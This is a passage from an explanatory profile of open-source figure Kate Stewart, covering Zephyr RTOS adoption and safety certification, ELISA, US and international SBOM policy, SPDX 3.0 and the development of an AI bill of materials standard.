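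She also worried about having to notify customers, since anyone can download Zephyr without telling the project. The project addresses this with a free registry. Members, and companies that can show they use Zephyr in a product, receive details of flaws under embargo and can warn their own customers. Under the Act, stewards' duty to inform users is narrower than she feared, covering severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. Her prediction that "sanity will prevail" was fairly safe on fines, since the Act exempts stewards from them.

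### How widely companies use Zephyr

In March 2026 the foundation published *Zephyr Turns 10* (Trinkenreich, Lawson and Carter, 2026), a survey report for the project's tenth anniversary, with a foreword by Stewart. In the survey, 70% of organisations in the United States and Canada, and 62% in Europe, already used Zephyr in commercial products. Across the whole survey, 69% planned to use it more and 1% planned to use it less.

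Those figures are not market shares. In *Zephyr at 10*, Carter (2026) reports a sample of 413 professionals, plus interviews, and thanks Intel and the Zephyr board for making the research possible. The Linux Foundation's questionnaire, *The technology's impact on RTOS, organizations, and community*, was open to users of any RTOS and offered a reward for taking part. Stewart said that many people who didn't use Zephyr had replied, but a survey that opens with "Zephyr is turning 10" will appeal most to people who care about Zephyr, so its results are better evidence of what those people need. In the survey, 52% of the organisations supported their Zephyr products for five to ten years or longer, which is another reason to doubt that five years of upstream support will be enough.

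The products in Stewart's slides are firmer evidence of use. They include Oticon hearing aids, Vestas wind turbines, Google Chromebooks and a satellite. Her favourite seems to be a solar-powered cattle collar that monitors the animal's movement and sends a signal to a satellite about once a day.

Many people also work on the code. In the month to 9 August 2026, 436 people contributed to Zephyr, against 59 for NuttX, the next busiest of the 11 small operating systems she compared. The gap is partly because Zephyr keeps in one place many components that users of other systems have to find separately. Stewart had earlier said on an OpenSSF podcast, released in September 2025, that Zephyr was the fifth most active Linux Foundation project and the 25th most active open-source project anywhere. Those rankings date from about April. She described their source, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation,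 as having "some degree of separation" from her project, but the separation is limited because that foundation is itself part of the Linux Foundation.

### Certifying code that keeps changing

Developers had asked for both security and safety in 2015, and safety has taken longer. Zephyr is aiming to meet IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as the controls that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Its target is SIL 3, the second highest of the standard's four levels of rigour.

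Standards of this kind usually assume a "V-model" of development. Engineers work down one side of the V, from the overall requirements through the architecture and detailed design to the code, then up the other side, testing the code against the design, the architecture and finally the requirements. An assessor should be able to pick a requirement, such as always running urgent tasks before less urgent ones, and trace it to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

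Open-source developers rarely work in that order. Someone who needs a feature sends in the code, and the maintainers accept it if they like it, perhaps without a written requirement. Stewart's slides list the resulting gaps: specifications, thorough documentation and links from requirements to code. Assessors may also know little about the many contributors.

Zephyr also changes quickly. It took in 3,331 changes in the month to 9 August, or about four and a half an hour. A certificate applies to a particular version, so after each change to the certified code someone has to work out which evidence still holds. Freezing the code would solve that problem but leave known security flaws in place. Stewart told OpenSSF that the challenge was to do safety analysis at scale "with vulnerabilities happening all the time".

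The Zephyr project plans to certify only a limited part of the kernel and its interfaces at first. It has chosen a route in IEC 61508 meant for existing software whose developers didn't follow the standard from the start, so contributors are now supplying the missing evidence by writing requirements and linking them to code and tests. The project has also adopted coding rules based on MISRA, a set of guidelines for safer C programs. It plans to certify this part of Zephyr as a "safety element out of context", meaning its developers analyse it without knowing what product it will go into and tell manufacturers how to use it safely. A manufacturer would still have to show that its whole machine was safe.

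Stewart would like the certified part to grow through contributions, as the code does. If a company analyses a Bluetooth driver for its own product, it could send the requirements and tests upstream, where the maintainers would confirm that they were right. She is applying the argument she once made to Motorola's lawyers to this paperwork. Companies may be harder to persuade this time, because safety analysis is expensive and sharing it would save their competitors the expense.

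Progress has been much slower than the project expected. In January 2021 it announced that its first safety certification would come later that year. By 2025 it had concept approval, but the Zephyr Project's *From Smart Devices to Satellites* (2026), dated 20 August, says it still did not have the certificate. Concept approval means that the certification authority has accepted the plan and agreed that it can lead to certification if the project does all the work. The project does that work in the second phase, when it completes the requirements, safety analysis, links and tests. If enough members are interested, it may then seek certification under ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars.

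Showing that a system meets safety requirements is far harder with Linux, which changes constantly. Torvalds counted more than 11,000 changes from over 1,700 people in the two weeks before the first test version of Linux 6.12. The foundation launched ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) in February 2019, with Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota as founding members. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Stewart said that companies lacked the documentation and tools to show that a Linux-based system met safety requirements, and that earlier attempts had been too small to establish an accepted method.

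According to *ELISA Project Momentum Continues* (Yu, 2020), ELISA develops shared tools and processes that companies can use to certify their own systems. It doesn't aim to certify Linux itself. By then it had working groups on the kernel's development process, safety architecture and medical devices, and was forming one for cars. This division makes sense because an infusion pump and a car's instrument panel use different parts of Linux and can fail in different ways.

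Stewart's role in ELISA has been a little more hands-on than fundraising. Her nomination for its technical steering committee describes her as involved from the beginning and as a former co-chair of the medical group (Stewart, in *[NOMINATION 2026 TSC]: Kate Stewart*). She told OpenSSF in 2025 that ELISA was still looking for a path to certification similar to Zephyr's and both projects moved forward "bit by bit".

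## What part has she played in policy on bills of materials for software and AI?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and software experts together to work out what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should be. Stewart said on OpenSSF's podcast that she went to the first meeting as a "fly on the wall" but spoke up, which led to her attending the second. The podcast's host, CRob, remembered her as one of the presenters there. She went on to co-lead the working group on formats and tooling, and took part in the "framing" discussions about an SBOM's basic contents.

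She already had a format to offer, SPDX, but some participants didn't want all of it. In her interview with Petersson, she recalled that the security people disliked licensing. She told them that they needed the same facts about a package as the lawyers did, and should build on what existed. As a founder of SPDX she had an interest in that answer, but it was sensible, and the SPDX group had reached it years earlier at its meeting in Omaha.

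The discussions also changed SPDX. Participants raised the problem of "known unknowns", gaps that an SBOM's author is aware of, and Stewart said the SPDX team made sure version 2.2 had an explicit way to flag them.

NTIA published its list of minimum elements on 12 July 2021. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the list was for federal agencies and responded to Executive Order 14028, a presidential order on cybersecurity. The list had seven data fields: each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, plus the SBOM's author and the time of writing. Stewart says she took part in the working group and the framing discussions, but she doesn't say that she wrote this list.

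According to Stewart, an OpenSSF group called SBOM Everywhere kept the discussion going during the gap before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took over the work. She has worked on SBOM Everywhere with Josh Bressers since it started, trying to bring in people with different needs. The group began sorting SBOMs into types, and CISA's participants picked up the idea. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* credits the resulting paper to a community-led group on tooling. Stewart also worked on tools and formats under CISA, where she helped revise the framing document and agree on more fields. She said lawyers at those meetings persuaded the others to keep licences in.

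### What the government requires

None of these groups could make rules. According to a notice for the CISA documents from the SBOM community (2024), CISA supplied the venue and logistics but did not write or endorse the results. CISA repeatedly told participants that US government policy was outside the scope of their discussions.

M-22-18, a memorandum to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, led to a standard form on which software suppliers attested to how they developed their products. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by the office's director on 23 January 2026, rescinded that memorandum and called its processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides what assurances to ask for. An agency may write a contract that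 entitles it to a current SBOM on request. If the product is a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the software actually running.

Six months later, on 29 July, CISA and 17 other American and foreign agencies replaced the NTIA list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) creates no new requirements but urges organisations to produce and request SBOMs. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* counts 17 data fields, up from seven. One of the ten new fields is the component's licence, information that security people had once resisted, and CISA suggests SPDX identifiers for it.

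US policy in late 2026 is therefore mostly a matter of what customers ask for. For example, Greenberg Traurig warned that contractors interested in Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, would need detailed bills of materials covering their whole supply chain. Makers of products for the EU also have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Six types of SBOM

Stewart compared arguments about SBOMs to the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man describes the part he happens to touch. Two accurate SBOMs for the same product can look very different if one comes from its source code and the other from a running device. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* describes six types:

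| Type | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Components planned for a product, some of which may not exist yet | Hard to produce and short on detail |
| Source | Source files and dependencies in the development environment | Can list code that never reaches the product |
| Build | What went into the finished program, recorded while building it | Can miss indirect dependencies and those loaded later |
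| Analysed | A finished program, examined afterwards by a tool | The tool may overlook or misidentify components |
| Deployed | Software installed on a system, with its configuration | Can include code the system never uses |
| Runtime | What a system loads and contacts while running | May need a long period of observation |

Stewart prefers records from the build when they are available. She told OpenSSF that tools that analyse a program afterwards are guessing, although guessing is reasonable if there is nothing better. O'Neall gave Petersson the example of a project whose metadata specifies "the latest version" of a library. A tool that reads the metadata later can't determine which version the build used.

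Suppose a company sells a thermostat whose software includes a networking library, and a researcher finds a flaw in one of the library's files, `mqtt.c`. The company could deal with it like this:

1. A scanner finds the library in the source SBOM and reports that the thermostat may be vulnerable.
2. The company checks the build SBOM, which lists every source file compiled into the product. The thermostat doesn't use that protocol, so the build left `mqtt.c` out.
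3. The company compares cryptographic fingerprints to make sure that the SBOM belongs to the version it shipped.
4. It publishes a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a notice telling customers that the flaw does not affect the thermostat.

In an interview quoted by Anchore, Stewart said the aim was to be able to state with authority that "that file with the vulnerability is not in my image". A company that can say this has nothing to fix, which saves a lot of work if every change to a product means repeating its safety tests.

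The method needs a build SBOM that lists individual files. Stewart pointed out that some SBOMs list only components, and in this case such an SBOM would name the library without showing which of its files were in the build. The list must also be complete, because a file that the SBOM omits by mistake looks the same as one that the build left out. According to CISA's 2026 guidance, customers should be able to rely on a component's absence from an SBOM. But the guidance has no test for missing components, as TechInformed pointed out in its headline, so customers still have to trust the company's build process.

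Stewart also criticises how the early SBOM work handled dependencies. She told OpenSSF that the work's simplifications were "starting to come back to bite us", giving the example that it recognised only one relationship, "includes". A program can include a library in two main ways. With static linking, the build copies the library's code into the program, so fixing a flaw means rebuilding every program that has a copy. With dynamic linking, the program loads a separate library file when it runs, and replacing that one file may be enough. An SBOM that records only "includes" doesn't show the owner which repair is needed. The 2026 elements still describe a dependency as one component including another, so her criticism applies to them too. They do at least cover whether the SBOM dates from before, during or after the build, a rough version of the six types.

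### SPDX 3.0

Stewart said SPDX had dealt with these relationships long before the wider SBOM community was ready to discuss them. Version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, goes further. Earlier SPDX files mostly described a product at one moment. About five years before her January 2025 interview with Petersson, the SPDX team noticed that the large organisations it worked with were all loading these files into their own databases, so it redesigned the format for that use.

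In SPDX 3.0, packages, files and data sets are all "elements", and relationships connect them into a graph. For example, a delivery robot's software might contain a vision model linked to the street photographs used to train it. If the company retrains the model with more photographs, it adds elements for the new model and data and changes the links. The old elements stay as they were, so the company can still find out what was in the robot before the retraining. It can also start from a data set and find every product with a model trained on it.

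O'Neall said that a representative of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, wanted an SBOM that updated with every change to a project's code. Rescanning everything each time would be far too slow, but adding a few elements would be manageable. He and Stewart differed slightly on SPDX's scope. O'Neall saw it as a format for sending data between systems. Stewart agreed that it shouldn't dictate what companies keep in their databases, but she expected them to use it internally and thought the team was "threading a line".

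The redesign required toolmakers to update their software. Stewart asked Petersson's listeners for help and said that SPDX had no large companies really pushing the change. She said that only one earlier version had involved a comparable transition, and that far fewer tools existed then.

SPDX 3.0 divides its fields into profiles, so that people can use the parts they need. It has profiles for subjects such as licensing, security and builds, and new ones for AI models and data sets. That is why the "S" in SPDX changed from "software" to "system". Stewart gave the example of a self-driving car, which depends on its training data as well as its code.

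### A bill of materials for AI

The new profiles came from a working group that the SPDX community formed in 2021. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group worked. Stewart is the sixth of the paper's seven authors. A first version appeared in October 2025.

The group held open weekly calls and made decisions by consensus. By May 2024 it had met 82 times with 92 participants, but only 20 had attended more than six meetings, so a fairly small core did much of the work. The members listed possible fields and compared them with existing ways of documenting AI, such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, performance and limits. They considered 103 fields and kept only those that were relevant, that they could represent and that they agreed were necessary.

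The paper gives the final total as 36, with 20 fields for AI models and 18 for data sets. Those add up to 38, perhaps because two fields appear in both profiles. Only 11 are compulsory. The main subjects are:

- **AI models:** type, training, settings, performance measures, energy use, known limits and safety risks.
- **Data sets:** source, size, collection, preparation, intended use, known biases and sensitive personal information.

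The group changed some details in response to outsiders' comments. After someone at a 2023 conference asked whether users could search the energy figures, it replaced free text with structured data.

Participants resisted early drafts that tried to record everything, because most organisations don't keep such detailed information. For example, the group settled on one field for biases the developer already knows about, rather than a list of every possible kind. Stewart criticised much the same compromise in the early SBOM work, where a simple list was easier to adopt but left out things that mattered later. Her group probably had little choice, because a field is useless if nobody can fill it in.

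The authors present the whole process as "action research", in which researchers try to solve a practical problem and study their own attempt. They admit that they applied this description afterwards. They also tested the result in four ways:

- **Regulations:** The fields could represent 13 of 14 kinds of information required by two articles of the EU AI Act, and everything the authors looked for in American and European medical-device rules. The medical result is partly due to general-purpose text fields, which are harder for software to check. Two authors did the analysis, and Stewart and the lead author reviewed it.
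- **Industry uses:** The authors took six uses for AI SBOMs from a group convened by CISA and drew 46 requirements from eight related studies. The fields could represent all 46. Reviewers were broadly positive but said that a line-by-line check would take longer.
- **Interviews:** Ten practitioners from outside the group explained what they would want to know, without seeing the proposed fields. The standard covered all of it except configuration and deployment, which the authors postponed to version 3.1.
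- **A company trial:** At a large multinational software company, the fields covered everything on the developers' internal checklists and could supply 60% of the fields in its model cards. For models from other suppliers, automated tools could fill in 40% of the fields.

The first three tests are useful because they show that SPDX has fields for the information, but they don't show that anyone has it. The company trial is better evidence of that, though its 40% figure leaves a lot of work for people. The paper also describes the current fields as suited to traditional AI and in urgent need of adapting for systems built on large general-purpose models. The planned additions for version 3.1 cover prompts and the identity and abilities of AI agents.

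In 2024 Stewart also wrote a practical guide with Karen Bennet, Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and Arthit Suriyawongkul. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* explains how to document algorithms, data collection, software libraries, licences and compliance with standards.

### Her views on AI and training data

By March 2019, when she was a candidate at the Open Source Initiative, Stewart was thinking about training data, mainly as a licensing problem. In *Kate Stewart, 2019*, she predicted that open hardware and "the use of data sets to train software" would bring more new licences. She wanted the organisation to remain a trusted judge of which ones were really open, and complained that people had recently called licences open when they clearly weren't.

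By 2025 she was talking more about safety. She told OpenSSF that bills of materials had to cover whole systems because "you can have poison data sets all over the place", meaning data corrupted so that a model learns the wrong thing. She said investigators would also need to know about bad training to work out what had gone wrong. That April she gave a keynote at a software research conference in Ottawa. Its abstract, *Mining BOMs for Improving Supply Chain Efficiency & Resilience* (Stewart, 2025), lists security, licensing, operations, safety and AI as kinds of risk that people could analyse with data from bills of materials. It also raises the question of how to keep checking the safety of products whose open-source parts continue to change.

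In her clearest statement on the subject, quoted by Anchore, Stewart said that "source code is to build artifacts as data sets are to AI models." She added that the data sets are "what's biasing the behavior". The comparison works well for tracing problems. If a company learns that a set of photographs is corrupt, it can look up which models it trained on them, as it would look up which products contain a flawed library.

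The comparison between training data and source code works less well for understanding what a model will do. A programmer can often see why a program fails by reading its source code, but looking through millions of photographs won't explain a model's mistakes that way. The model also depends on the training method and settings, which is why the AI profile has fields for those too. An AI BOM usually only identifies the data, so someone who wants to inspect the data still needs access to it.

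Companies may not want to give that access, or even name the data. Petersson told Stewart that AI developers had big financial incentives to keep their training data secret. She replied that companies still needed to know what data they had, even if they kept it to themselves. He said the companies knew very well what they had used and would be in trouble if they disclosed it. "That certainly happens", she said, but she still wanted them to be able to search their records in a structured way.

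Petersson was probably too confident that companies know. One of the ten practitioners in the AI BOM study, an engineer at a start-up, said his company usually put off documentation and suffered for it later. Stewart's advice is useful to a company like that even if nobody outside sees the records, but it doesn't help the customer. Another of the ten, a data scientist, wanted to know what data had gone into a model, which groups of people it represented and what biases it had. A customer can't learn those things from a private record. As a partial remedy for SBOMs in general, CISA's 2026 guidance suggests that authors state whether they don't know a piece of information or are withholding it, so that a customer at least knows there is something to ask about.

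### Slow adoption

Few developers were keeping good records when the guide came out. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), which announced the guide that November, acknowledged that adoption had been slow and that many AI BOMs were incomplete or inaccurate. It attributed this to gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems. A guide can help with those problems, but Rajbahadur and colleagues also describe some that it can't. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lack a complete model card. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers have used for years, do not fully disclose their sources. A thorough AI BOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes.

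In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first minimum elements for AI SBOMs, to supplement those for ordinary SBOMs. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI credited its Italian and German counterparts with negotiating the elements and expected the list to change as AI develops. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the list is voluntary, but parallel duties under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect. Stewart expects companies to respond to binding rules, and told Anchore, when speaking about the Cyber Resilience Act, that "people don't do things unless they have to".
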